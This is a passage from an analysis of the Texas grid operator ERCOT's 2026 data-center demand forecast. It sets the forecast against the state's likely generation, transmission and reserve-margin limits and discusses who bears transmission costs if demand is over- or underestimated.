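On 20 August, the PUCT excused ERCOT from the August deadline for classification, according to ERCOT's *PUC Approval of Good Cause Exceptions Relating To Batch Zero Process* (2026). The commission also let projects with conditional base load status enter the two stability assessments, which every large site must pass before it can draw power. Without this exception, the audit would have set back even sound projects by months. About 2 GW of large loads were expected in the first assessment and up to 6.9 GW in the second.

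ERCOT also received 41 requests for exceptions from developers that could not strictly meet the criteria. It planned to reject at least 27, including 21 from projects without a qualifying study, and to consider 11, nine of which were about the deadline for security. Projects without a qualifying study were the largest group excluded in the July screening, and rejecting their requests would avoid reopening the screening for that group.

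### Conditional classes and a late forecast

On 3 September, ERCOT told the utilities how it had provisionally classified their projects. A project's place could depend on passing the audit, correcting its dynamic model or obtaining an exception from the PUCT, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). Developers could dispute an exclusion or a move from base load to studied load. A project that moved to studied load had to bring its security up to $50,000 per MW within seven business days or leave Batch Zero.

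Some utilities had submitted sites as already energized that ERCOT believed did not qualify. ERCOT planned to ask the PUCT to let these sites try another route and gave them 14 business days to send new documents. The forecast automatically counts energized sites as base load, so disagreement over which sites were already running meant there was a real risk of counting some of them twice.

ERCOT gave no megawatt totals in the notice, and conditional totals would have been an unreliable basis for a forecast. In August, ERCOT had recommended that the adjusted forecast wait for the final classification of base load, arguing that verified projects would make the forecast more accurate than the alternatives. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* that officials at the PUCT's August meeting acknowledged the pause could affect both the forecast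 and the Reliability Assessment.

Waiting was defensible, but ERCOT could have released a range in September based on the conditional classes and clearly labeled it as provisional. Because it didn't, the only official long-term forecast was still the 368 GW one that ERCOT and the PUCT had agreed to replace.

As of 6 December, ERCOT planned to file the results of both reviews on 10 December, before the PUCT's open meeting on 17 December. It had not asked to move the April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero results, but could still do so. In August, ERCOT said it did not yet know how the delay would affect the study.

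## How much demand Texas could supply by 2032

ERCOT's audit can confirm that a developer has land, a tenant and transformers, but not that power plants will be ready to supply the site. To serve the April forecast, Texas would have to add about 46 GW of dependable supply every year until 2032. The United States added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Developers planned 86 GW for 2026, but half was solar, which produces nothing at night.

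### Capacity after dark

Nameplate capacity is the most a generating unit can produce in normal sustained operation. ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2026) for August lists about 193 GW of nameplate capacity from the grid's plants, batteries and ties to other grids, more than twice the record peak demand. ERCOT expected less than half of that capacity to be available between 9 and 10 p.m., the riskiest hour of that month's peak day.

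| Type | Nameplate (MW) | Expected, 9 to 10 p.m. (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | 69,764 | 53,154 |
| Coal | 13,705 | 12,663 |
| Nuclear | 5,268 | 4,973 |
| Wind | 40,584 | 15,555 |
| Solar | 39,737 | 0 |
| Batteries | 21,400 | 4,868 |
| Other | 2,461 | 1,640 |
| Total | 192,920 | 92,853 |

Batteries contribute so little because they have already been discharging for much of the evening. The gas figure is below nameplate capacity partly because some plants belong to factories that use the power themselves. The wind figure is a median, and in the worst 5 percent of ERCOT's simulations wind supplied less than 5,939 MW.

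After subtracting 5,975 MW for plants that would probably be out of service, ERCOT had 86,148 MW to meet an expected demand of 86,001 MW. It could also draw on 4,235 MW of emergency resources and expected cuts by cryptocurrency mines before declaring an emergency. It put the chance of an emergency in that hour at 6 percent, below the 10 percent it treats as elevated. The grid was adequate for the summer of 2026, but it had very little spare capacity at night for new customers. ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2026) for October, the newest edition with capacity figures, lists a slightly higher nameplate capacity of 194,773 MW.

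Demand is much easier to meet in the afternoon. Utility Dive reported that solar output reached a record 35 GW on 30 July, and that Doug Lewin, who works on Texas energy markets for Google, credited solar with preventing emergencies that month. Google has an interest in the matter because it wants to connect data centers, but Lewin's point is sound for daylight hours.

Data centers use power constantly, which makes demand at night harder to meet. According to ERCOT, newly connected large loads were keeping demand high later into the evening, which left less energy in the batteries and moved the main risk to between 9 p.m. and midnight. Texas RE, which monitors grid reliability in the region, reports in *NERC and ERCOT Reliability Reports* (2026) that ERCOT forecasts nearly equal demand growth from 2026 to 2028 in the late-afternoon peak hour (26.7 GW) and in the evening hour when demand minus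 wind and solar is highest (26.9 GW). If air conditioning were driving the growth, the afternoon figure would probably be much larger than the evening one.

Winter has a similar problem. Electric heating often peaks before sunrise, as Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust* explains, and a cold morning with weak wind once set the record for demand not met by wind and solar. In the winter outlooks Texas RE presented, the riskiest hour was 7 to 8 a.m. in all three months.

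### What Texas has been building

Texas builds power plants quickly by American standards. ERCOT's *2025 State of the Grid* (2026) reports more than 16 GW of new supply in 2025 and about 62 GW from 2021 through 2025. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT’s Market is Transitioning Toward Storage and Solar* cites an earlier ERCOT count of just over 11 GW for 2025, which is probably lower because ERCOT made it before the year ended. In that count, batteries and solar made up almost 90 percent of the new capacity, and gas only about 520 MW.

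From 2016 through 2025, Texas added 9,365 MW of thermal plants, which burn fuel or use nuclear heat, and retired 10,227 MW. That left the grid with 862 MW less capacity that can run all night in any weather. More retirements are likely because 40 percent of the thermal fleet is over 30 years old.

ERCOT projected 284.5 GW of nameplate capacity for the end of 2030, up from 184.9 GW in 2025, which would require net additions of almost 20 GW a year. The projection includes planned projects with signed connection agreements and every project seeking money from the Texas Energy Fund, the state's loan program for power plants. Even with every solar panel and wind turbine at full output, this capacity would be 35 GW short of the April forecast's 2030 peak.

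### The generation queue

Power plants have a separate connection queue from large customers. At the end of June 2026, it held 1,949 active requests totaling 462.8 GW, according to Vegas. Solar and batteries made up about 72 percent. Meeting the forecast demand would be harder than this total suggests, even though the total exceeds 368 GW.

The next table estimates, in gigawatts, how much of this capacity would help after 9 p.m. It uses the August shares for wind (38 percent) and batteries (23 percent) and generously assumes that new gas and other plants always run at full output.

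| Type | Added 2021–2025 | Useful after 9 p.m. | June 2026 queue | Useful after 9 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 31 | 0 | 161.6 | 0 |
| Batteries | 16 | 3.6 | 170.9 | 38.9 |
| Wind | 10 | 3.8 | 48.0 | 18.4 |
| Gas and other | 5 | 5.0 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Total | 62 | 12.5 | 462.8 | 139.6 |

Five years of very fast building added only about 2.5 GW a year of late-evening supply. If Texas built the entire queue and retired nothing, it would have about 232 GW in that hour, 135 GW less than the April forecast for 2032.

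| Built by summer 2032 | Supply after 9 p.m. (GW) |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 93 |
| The 2021–2025 pace for six years | 108 |
| A quarter of the June 2026 queue | 128 |
| Half of the queue | 163 |
| All of the queue | 232 |

These figures are also rough estimates of the highest peak Texas could serve. Outages would reduce supply by about 6 GW, but demand after 9 p.m. was also about 6 GW below the afternoon peak in ERCOT's 2026 forecasts, so the two roughly cancel out. The estimates do not account for retirements, which would lower them, or for plants that developers have not yet proposed, which would raise them.

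Building a quarter of the queue looks difficult but possible. It would include about 19 GW of gas, more than twice what ERCOT expects by the end of 2029. Building half would take about 6.5 GW of new gas a year, more than the 6.3 GW that developers planned for the whole country in 2026 (Energy Central, 2026). Meeting even the 175 GW peak that Vegas gave state senators in July would require almost 60 percent of the queue, unless customers cut their use or generate their own power.

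Gas developers are responding to the demand. Blockspace reported in *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* that gas developers' requests to connect to the grid rose from 26 GW in October 2024 to 48 GW in late 2025. ERCOT counted 80 GW of these requests at the end of July 2026. Solar and battery requests fell by almost 9 GW that month. Mey found that nobody was planning a new coal plant on the ERCOT grid.

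Solar panels and batteries could in principle supply data centers all night. Developers can build them faster than gas plants, and Texas has a lot of both. But the batteries in the June queue would hold only 410 gigawatt-hours, enough for 2.4 hours at full output. Over a 12-hour night, they could supply an average of 34 GW if they started full and lost no energy. Data centers with a combined capacity of 100 GW, running at 80 percent, would use 960 gigawatt-hours overnight, more than twice what those batteries hold. Texas would also need enough extra panels to recharge the batteries every day, including in winter.

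### Turbines, transformers and power lines

Manufacturers can't make turbines fast enough for the gas plants developers want to build. Latitude Media's *Is the Texas grid overestimating load growth* reported in May 2025 that demand for turbines vastly exceeded manufacturing capacity and that high costs would probably persist into the 2030s. Several finalists for Texas Energy Fund loans had already dropped out, some blaming equipment constraints and others saying their projects would not be profitable.

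The following summer, the consulting firm Ascend Analytics still named turbine shortages, development times of several years and connection bottlenecks as the limits on new generation (Wilden, 2026, *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*). ERCOT expected about 8.8 GW of new gas plants by the end of 2029. According to ERCOT, two units totaling 408 MW, both backed by the Texas Energy Fund, had received approval to connect for testing by June 2026.

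Some of the delay is financial. ERCOT runs an energy-only market, in which plants earn money mainly by selling electricity and get no separate payment for being available in future years. Ascend argues that this market no longer gives investors enough certainty to finance plants that can run on demand. Vegas wrote in ERCOT's annual report that wholesale prices, adjusted for inflation, had been low for two years. Developers can't finance a gas plant on a forecast of enormous demand if lenders doubt the forecast and current prices are low. High prices could quickly make financing easier, but a plant ordered in 2029 might not be running by 2032.

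Transformers and workers are scarce too. Brent Nelson, an Ascend executive, told Latitude Media that developers can't "buy an unlimited number of transformers" or create unlimited labor. Data centers, power plants and new lines all need transformers, so building more of one leaves fewer for the others. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) listed shortages of power equipment and delays in grid connections among the limits on data centers worldwide. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable's account of the agency's outlook, lists Texas among the places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can support.

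Texas also has to transmit the power, and its largest project for doing so is a network of 765-kilovolt lines, which carry far more than the 345-kilovolt lines that now form the backbone of the grid. The PUCT approved the higher voltage in April 2025. ERCOT plans more than 2,400 miles of these lines and 20 substations, according to its annual report. In 2025, Texas utilities added or upgraded just over 540 miles of lines of all kinds.

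The backlog is similar when measured in dollars. In July 2026, ERCOT estimated that all transmission projects in engineering, routing, licensing and construction would cost $55.5 billion. Utilities had put about $0.6 billion of projects into service so far that year and planned another $6.5 billion by December. At that pace, completing the existing projects would take almost eight years. The pace should rise as the large 765-kilovolt projects finish, but the list will also grow, since ERCOT was reviewing another $22.9 billion of proposals.

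Until those lines are ready, spare power in one part of Texas may not reach a data center in another. ERCOT already holds back some coastal wind power because the lines out of South Texas can't carry it all, and warns of limits on imports into Far West Texas.

### Power on site and cuts at the peak

A data center can avoid some of these limits by building its own power plant. S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025) reported that the difficulty of connecting so much load was leading companies to develop data centers and power plants together. In June 2026, the energy data company Enverus counted 23 projects, totaling about 12 GW, that had bypassed the connection queue this way, according to Haubert's *ERCOT Large Load* (2026).

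A data center with an on-site power plant can avoid waiting for a transmission line, but it still has to wait for a turbine. If it buys a turbine that a grid plant would otherwise have used, the state's total supply stays the same. AI data centers are also hard for a small plant to serve because their demand can swing quickly and widely. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* notes that these swings can strain on-site gas plants, which is why on-site batteries are becoming important.

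A developer could instead build next to an existing plant and take its power, but that would leave less for everyone else. Senate Bill 6 protects ERCOT's ability to use such a plant for the rest of the grid in an emergency. Vegas told senators that this provision applies only to plants that existed before 1 September 2025, so a developer who builds a new plant avoids it. This is a sensible incentive because only a new plant adds supply.

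Cutting demand at the right time may do more than on-site generation. If the grid has some spare supply in its tightest hour, the amount of new load it can connect is:

New load = spare supply ÷ (1 − share of demand cut in that hour)

With 20 GW to spare, Texas could connect 20 GW of data centers that never cut their use of grid power, about 27 GW that cut it by a quarter, or 40 GW that cut it by half. A site could use less grid power by pausing computing, moving it to another state, or switching to batteries and backup generators.

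Customers can already let ERCOT control their demand directly or accept payment to cut it in an emergency. Butler describes a new voluntary category in which sites would reduce their use within 30 minutes when fast-acting reserves fell below 3,100 MW and could not recover in time. ERCOT was also building software to send instructions to large loads. The first version, planned for June 2026, covered only sites that share a connection with a power plant. Later versions would add the voluntary category and sites with backup generators for at least half of their load.

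Flexibility can't make the April forecast achievable, though. If Texas built half of the generation queue, it could serve the core forecast and have about 51 GW left for new medium and large loads. The April filing contains 256 GW of these loads, so they would have to cut their use by 80 percent. Nelson told Latitude Media in 2025 that ERCOT's own modeling assumed about 85 percent of new load could be curtailed in peak conditions, and called this "a little bit aggressive".

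The length of the shortage matters as much as its depth. A company might accept cuts for 50 hours a year in exchange for connecting two years earlier. But if data centers outgrow the supply available after dark, the shortage returns every evening and can last until morning, which few AI companies would accept.

### The world's data centers and the cost of building

The utilities' submissions also look implausible when set against the world market. They include 186,958 MW of new Texas data centers for 2030. If these ran at an average of 80 percent of their requested power, they would use:

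186,958 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = about 1,310 terawatt-hours a year

IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the world's data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours (950 million megawatt-hours) in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The agency's November 2026 outlook raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000, Asianet Newsable reported. The new Texas sites alone would use about 30 percent more electricity than the newer projection for all the world's data centers, and 2.7 times as much as all of ERCOT's customers used in 2025.

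Even at 50 percent use, the Texas sites would need about 820 terawatt-hours, which would leave very little of the world total for Virginia, China, Europe and every existing data center. The IEA earlier projected growth of 465 terawatt-hours in five years, enough to run about 66 GW of new data centers at 80 percent use. If Texas got a fifth of that growth, it would have about 13 GW.

The IEA's forecast could be too low. The agency acknowledges that growth depends on investors' expectations and financing, and it sees more room for growth in the longer term than in the next few years. But even if the world's data centers used twice as much electricity in 2030 as the November figure, the submissions would imply that new sites in Texas used about two thirds of the total.

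The cost is similarly implausible. OpenAI's 2025 plan for its Stargate data centers was $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the Texas submissions for 2030 would cost about $9.3 trillion, more than twice the $4 trillion that an Asianet Newsable headline gave for data center-related investment worldwide. This estimate is rough because it relies on one company's plan, and many sites will hold cheaper equipment than Stargate. But the Texas projects would fit within $4 trillion only if they cost less than about $21 billion per gigawatt and nobody built data centers elsewhere.

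### Independent forecasts

Analysts outside ERCOT mostly agree that demand cannot reach the April forecast, but few have published their own peak estimates. Eli Rubin of EBW Analytics Group called a tripling of the record by 2029 "all but physically impossible" (Rigzone, *ERCOT Sees Demand More Than Quadrupling Current Peak*). BloombergNEF estimated that the governor's audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The table includes federal and intergovernmental figures for comparison, although they measure different things.

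| Author and date | Target year | Estimate | Method | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend Analytics, August 2026 | 2030 | 120 GW peak | Delays, a 55.4 percent success rate and limits on new supply | Sells forecasts to power companies and investors |
| EBW, spring 2026 | 2029 | Far below 278 GW | Judgment about the pace of growth | Sells energy market analysis |
| BloombergNEF, August 2026 | None | 49.8 GW of data centers at risk of delay | Estimate of load affected by the audit | Sells research to companies and investors |
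| Enverus, June 2026 | None | 21.7 GW in Batch Zero, 37 GW deferred | 197 projects scored on 12 signs of readiness | Sells energy data and research |
| DNV with two ERCOT forecasters, 2026 | 2035 | 14.1 GW from data centers at the peak | Project tracking, national forecasts and meter data | Sells consulting to the energy industry |
| EIA, February 2026 | 2026 | 86 GW of new US generation | Inventory of developers' plans | None |
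| IEA, 2026 | 2030 | 950 TWh for the world's data centers | Central projection | None |

Ascend's forecast is the only one here of the statewide peak, and it is close to what Texas could supply by building about a quarter of the generation queue. In May 2025, Ascend forecast 119 GW for 2030, Latitude Media reported. Fifteen months later, the forecast had changed by only 1 GW, although developers had requested far more power. This makes sense if supply is the limit, because additional requests don't increase the supply of turbines. Over the same period, Ascend raised its estimate of the share of new load that would lack matching generation by 2030 from 71 percent to more than 80 percent.

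However, Ascend's forecast is less independent than it looks. It uses a 55.4 percent success rate, the same rate ERCOT calculated for officer-letter projects due in 2024. Ascend also sells market analysis to companies that finance and build power plants, and its criticism of the energy-only market suits many of them. The forecast may still be right, and it is unclear whether power developers would want a low one.

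Wilden compares Ascend's 120 GW with ERCOT figures of 208 GW and 138 GW for 2030, and dates the 208 GW figure to April. Both ERCOT figures match its 2025 forecasts. ERCOT's April 2026 forecast for 2030 was almost 320 GW, so the gap between Ascend's figure and ERCOT's latest filing was far wider than Wilden's article suggests.

Outside analysts can also estimate too low. In June, Enverus expected Batch Zero to include 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW. Six weeks later, ERCOT's preliminary screening found 326 eligible projects totaling about 205 GW. The audit may remove many of them, but Enverus was bound to miss some because it had started with only 197 projects.

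In September 2026, Utility Dive attributed a much lower long-term forecast to ERCOT, 154 GW by 2035, without naming the edition. The figure can't come from the April 2026 filing, which stops at 2032 and passes 154 GW in 2028. It is probably an extension of ERCOT's adjusted 2025 forecast, which planners had raised to about 150 GW for 2031, because another 1 GW a year would bring that to 154 GW in 2035. But the 2025 forecast ended in 2031, and the source of the extra four years is unclear.

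## What the forecast decides and what an error costs

ERCOT's long-term forecast goes into four studies that regulators, utilities and investors use to decide what to build. ERCOT produces three of them, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for grids in the United States and Canada, produces the last one in the table.

| Study | Period | Main result | Who acts on it |
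|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Transmission Plan | Next six years | Lines and substations the grid will need | Utilities propose projects, ERCOT reviews them and the PUCT approves new lines |
| Capacity, Demand and Reserves report (CDR) | Next five years | Reserve margins for each summer and winter | Investors, power companies and lawmakers |
| Reliability Assessment | Current year and three years ahead | Pass or fail against the Texas reliability standard | ERCOT proposes market changes and the PUCT decides |
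| Long-Term Reliability Assessment | Next ten years | Risk of shortages in each region | Regulators and grid operators |

### The transmission plan

For the Regional Transmission Plan, ERCOT's engineers add the forecast load to a model of the future grid and look for lines that would overload. For the 2025 plan, they used a discounted forecast instead of the utilities' 218 GW for 2031. ERCOT's *Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025) gives the peak they studied as 159 GW, about 9 GW more than ERCOT's planners gave for 2031 in a presentation that December. ERCOT does not explain the 9 GW difference.

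Even the discounted load required more lines than ERCOT had planned. The 2025 plan added a 765-kilovolt substation at Euclid, in Central Texas, and a line of about 130 miles. Together they would bring roughly 2,500 MW into the region. ERCOT staff asked the board to endorse the project because of reliability needs in 2030 (*LCRA TSC and CEHE Euclid 765-kV Substation and Transmission Line Addition*, 2026).

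The forecast also affects where Texas needs transmission lines. Congestion occurs when a full line forces ERCOT to run a more expensive plant closer to customers. ERCOT projected the cost of congestion in 2030 twice, once including officer-letter projects and once including only projects with signed contracts. Without the officer-letter projects, the cost on the lines out of West Texas was $209 million instead of $147 million, presumably because fewer data centers there would use the local wind and solar power. The cost was also higher on the lines from North Texas into Houston, at $141 million instead of $60 million, but lower in the Panhandle, at $45 million instead of $72 million.

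### Reserve margins

ERCOT normally publishes the CDR in May and December. Its main result is the planning reserve margin:

Reserve margin = (available capacity − firm peak demand) ÷ firm peak demand

Firm demand leaves out customers in programs that let ERCOT interrupt their supply. If available capacity is 110 GW and firm demand is 100 GW, the reserve margin is 10 percent. That margin has to cover plant outages, unusual weather and errors in the forecast. ERCOT (2025) also calculates a margin for the hour when demand minus wind and solar output is highest, which it considers a better guide to the risk of shortages.

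According to Sierra Club, ERCOT's December 2025 Capacity, Demand and Reserves (CDR) report showed a peak-hour reserve margin of 18.3 percent in summer 2026, falling below zero in 2028. *December ERCOT Report Warns Solar Growth But Lower Reserves*, an article on the consumer website Power Choice Texas, puts the margin below 12 percent in 2027. A negative margin means that the plants ERCOT counts could not meet the demand it counts. Blackouts would not necessarily follow, because developers can still add plants and ERCOT can delay new customers.

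According to Warnken and Olson (2026), in *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments*, the CDR's published scenarios varied how much large customers would cut their use under Senate Bill 6 and how much capacity the Texas Energy Fund would add. The table uses their load figures to estimate how the margin depends on which data centers ERCOT counts, keeping capacity the same. The results are approximate because the load figures may include some demand that ERCOT can interrupt.

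| Load counted | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without officer-letter projects | 22% | Below 21% | Below 16% |
| As published, with discounted officer letters | 18% | Below 12% | Below 0% |
| April 2026 forecast | −1% | Below −24% | Below −45% |

Officer letters added 16,792 MW to the 2028 forecast even after ERCOT's discount. Without them, the 2028 margin could be as high as 16 percent.

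The CDR also applies a stricter test to power plants than to future customers. To count, a planned plant needs a signed connection agreement, financial security, formal notice to start building the connection, and air permits if it burns fuel. A data center needed only an officer letter. Counting uncertain customers while leaving out uncertain plants lowers the margin, especially in later years, and ERCOT's discount corrects only part of this.

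Hanson and colleagues report that ERCOT also raised its target margin in 2026, giving NERC provisional targets of 22 percent for summer and 20 percent for winter, up from 13.75 percent. The 18.3 percent margin for summer 2026 is above the old target but below the new one, although neither supply nor demand changed. This comparison is rough because ERCOT may not calculate the targets in exactly the same way as the CDR margins.

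### The reliability standard and NERC's assessment

For the Reliability Assessment, ERCOT simulates every hour of a year and measures how often customers would lose power, how much load ERCOT would have to cut and how long the outages would last. The Texas standard sets a limit for each. ERCOT must run the test at least every three years, starting in 2026 with simulations of 2026 and 2029. If the grid fails the test, ERCOT must give the PUCT a list of possible changes to the electricity market and recommend one. An independent market monitor reviews the proposals.

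The April forecast would probably have done the most damage here. It put the 2029 peak at 278,003 MW, more than twice the 127,905 MW in the December 2025 CDR. Texas could not plausibly have passed the test with that much load. ERCOT would then have had to propose changes to fix a shortage caused mostly by data centers that may never be built, and customers could have ended up paying for those changes. By July, ERCOT was proposing to start with the Batch Zero forecast and add a low and a high estimate of studied load, which shows the uncertainty much better.

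NERC's assessment combines forecasts from every region, so an inflated figure for Texas can distort the total. Its 2025 edition projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW in ten years across all the areas it covers, while the April forecast projects growth of 255 GW in six years in Texas alone.

The 2025 edition found lower near-term risks for Texas than the year before, but rising risks later as large loads grow. Texas RE's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* places the main summer risk around 9 p.m. NERC had also noticed that newer forecasts for ERCOT showed slower growth over the next few years because data centers had been delayed or canceled.

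### The reports Texas did without in 2026

On 18 June, the PUCT chose the method for the adjusted forecast and let ERCOT skip the May 2026 CDR and the 2026 transmission plan. The commission's staff saw little value in a late CDR, which would have come out in September or October, just before the December edition. The commissioners agreed that ERCOT's transmission planners should work instead on Batch Zero, which ERCOT expected to give comparable results. ERCOT still had to meet NERC's planning requirements through a smaller study.

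ERCOT's *Generation Capacity Information in Lieu of May 2026 Report* (2026) announced a spreadsheet to replace the missing Capacity, Demand and Reserves (CDR) report. The spreadsheet covered expected generating capacity for five years but left out the demand forecast needed to calculate reserve margins. In August, ERCOT warned that the governor's audit would delay the Reliability Assessment again and could also delay the December 2026 CDR. A company deciding whether to finance a gas plant in the fall of 2026 therefore had to use reserve margins from December 2025.

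ERCOT initially sent NERC a placeholder that combined its new base forecast with the large loads from its adjusted 2025 forecast. Those large loads came to 47,783 MW for 2030 in the December 2025 CDR, compared with 199,542 MW in the April filing. ERCOT planned to replace the placeholder with the Batch Zero forecast in September. The audit made that impossible, so NERC's 2026 assessment probably uses the placeholder or another substitute.

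Line approvals went ahead without an agreed forecast. The PUCT approved two 765-kilovolt projects on 28 August, according to San Saba News' *PUC Approves Dinosaur and Drill Hole 765kV CCN Applications*. Both projects came from earlier plans, and stopping them would have delayed power to customers who were certain to need it. The dispute over the forecast therefore delayed the studies more than it delayed spending.

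According to its June newsletter, ERCOT's proposed longer-term remedy is to combine the transmission plan, its reviews of individual projects and the batch studies into one 18-month cycle, so that they all use the same assumptions. The board could consider the change in February 2027.

### How Texas pays for its lines

ERCOT's *2024 RTP 345-kV Plan and Texas 765-kV Strategic Transmission Expansion Plan* (2025) estimates the construction cost of the 765-kilovolt plan at $32.99 billion. Texas Public Policy Foundation's *An Economic Assessment of the 765-kV Strategic Transmission Expansion Plan* divides this into $17.2 billion for the lines, $4.7 billion for local upgrades in the Permian Basin and $11 billion for upgrades elsewhere. One group of lines, the Eastern Backbone, accounts for $9.384 billion, according to ERCOT's *AEP Texas, CPS Energy, Oncor and CNP Texas 765-kV STEP Eastern Backbone*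 (2025).

Customers pay much more than the construction cost because they also cover financing, taxes, maintenance and the utilities' profit. The foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the plan, puts the lifetime cost at nearly $100 billion. Bennett and Piracci (2026), writing for the foundation's energy project, estimate that the lines could add more than $3 billion a year to transmission charges. Spread over all the electricity that ERCOT's customers used in 2025, $3 billion is about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If consumption grew by half, it would be 0.4 cents. Growth can thus offset the cost of new lines by spreading it over more electricity, and ERCOT reports that transmission costs per megawatt-hour, adjusted for inflation, fell slightly over the past ten years.

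Texas pools these costs across the whole ERCOT grid, so a household in Houston helps pay for a line to a data center near Dallas. The PUCT sets a rate for each utility by dividing its approved annual transmission costs by the grid's average demand at the four summer peaks used for billing (4CP). Each local distribution utility pays those rates on its own customers' demand at the same peaks, then recovers the money through customers' bills.

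In July 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) proposed new terms in its *Rulemaking to Update Wholesale and IOU Retail Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026). The proposal would base transmission charges on the peaks of all 12 months (12CP) instead of four, which would make it harder to avoid charges by shutting down at the peaks. A large customer would also pay in cash for its own connection, and would pay for at least its contracted peak demand for 20 years, starting when the line was ready, even if its site was not. Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* gives 31 December 2026 as the legal deadline for changing the rules. As of 6 December, the PUCT did not appear to have adopted the proposal.

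Minimum billing would probably matter more to households than changing the number of peaks. *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable Innovative Rates*, from the electricity retailer group REPAIR, estimates that 12CP would save a residential customer $16.73 a year, while using six peaks would cost that customer an extra $4.82.

The proposal leaves open who pays for upgrades deeper in the grid. A data center would clearly have to pay for the wires at its own site, but a batch study may find that it also needs a larger line far away (Masum, 2026, *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*). The PUCT asked for comments on whether to charge customers directly for such lines. Until it decides, they remain part of the shared cost.

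### A line for 10 GW that serves 3 GW

Suppose utilities spend $10 billion on lines for 10 GW of data centers, and only 3 GW opens. The lines cost customers $1 billion a year, about the same ratio of annual to construction cost as in Bennett and Piracci's estimate. Assume that the rest of the grid costs $5 billion a year and that existing customers use 80 GW at the peaks that determine the charges. Their share is then:

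Existing customers' cost = total annual cost × 80 ÷ (80 + new load billed in GW)

Before the project, they pay the whole $5 billion. The table shows who pays the additional $1 billion, in millions of dollars a year.

| Case | Existing customers | Data centers that open | Absent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 GW opens | 333 | 667 | None |
| 3 GW opens, no security | 783 | 217 | 0 |
| 3 GW opens, security under the draft rules | 513 in the first year, then 783 | 207, then 217 | 280 once |
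| 3 GW opens, security under the final rules, no unpaid bills | 783 | 217 | 0 |
| 3 GW opens, all 10 GW pays minimum bills | 333 | 200 | 467 |

The missing 7 GW costs existing customers $450 million a year, but they would pay an extra $333 million even if the forecast were accurate. In this example, their costs fall only if more than 16 GW of new load arrives, so an accurate forecast does not guarantee that data centers cover the costs they add.

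At $50,000 per MW, the developers of the missing 7 GW would have posted $350 million in security. If the utility had no expenses to deduct, 80% of that, or $280 million, would have gone toward lowering transmission rates under the draft rules, enough to cover the gap for about seven months.

The final rules are more generous to developers. DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026) reports that the PUCT adopted them on 18 September and dropped a separate nonrefundable fee. At the proposed $50,000 per MW, that fee would have raised $500 million from 10 GW of customers. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) adds that a project can fall up to 24 months behind schedule before the utility must report its unused capacity to ERCOT. The utility then deducts any unpaid bills from the developer's security and returns the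 rest, so a developer with no unpaid bills gets a full refund while other customers pay for the idle line.

Minimum bills would protect existing customers much better, but only if the absent developers could pay. Many projects belong to companies created for a single site, which may have few assets if the project fails. If the developers stopped paying, their $350 million in security would cover about nine months of bills. A developer that withdrew before the line was ready might never receive a bill.

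The loss shrinks if other customers later use the spare capacity. Lines into West Texas can also carry wind and solar power out. In ERCOT's market, investors bear most of the loss from an unneeded power plant, and the extra supply tends to lower prices for everyone else. Customers would share that loss only if the state had lent the plant money or changed the market to pay for more capacity.

### What a low forecast costs

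A forecast that is too low can take years to correct. The PUCT ordered a plan for the Permian Basin in December 2023 and approved ERCOT's version in September 2024, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation (2026). ERCOT expects the plan's 765-kilovolt lines to enter service in 2031. A data center can open in less than half the time those lines take, so planners who underestimate demand in 2026 may not be able to catch up before the 2030s.

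In the meantime, congestion raises the cost of power. It cost about $1.06 billion on ERCOT's ten most congested lines and groups of lines in the year to September 2025. Outages caused part of this, and new lines would not eliminate all of it. Even if they did, the savings would cover only about a third of the annual cost of the 765-kilovolt plan, so the economic case for the plan depends heavily on new customers arriving.

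Building too few power plants would be worse, because prices would rise for every customer and ERCOT would have to cut power to some of them in the worst hours. In *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*, Cobler (2026) names high prices and blackouts as the risks if supply falls far behind demand.

For data centers, though, the first effect of a low forecast is usually delay, because ERCOT can limit how much power a new site gets until the lines are ready. A high forecast can also delay them. If absent developers hold capacity for two years before their utility has to report it, a company that is ready to build may have to wait for power that nobody is using.

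When planners overestimate the need for power lines, existing customers pay most of the cost, while developers bear much of the cost if too few lines are built. Overestimating the need for power plants hurts investors most, but a shortage of plants hurts all customers. It therefore makes sense to study lines early, since studies are cheap, but to require firm commitments before building them.

### Who wants what

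Utilities want to build. Texas Scorecard's *Oncor Pushing $33 Billion Power Project Expansion* quotes an Oncor vice president saying the company is "scaling up accordingly" to serve large customers. The article also notes the PUCT approved the Permian lines two days after a letter from Google, an Oncor customer. The timing alone is weak evidence that the letter influenced the decision, since the PUCT had approved the underlying plan seven months earlier.

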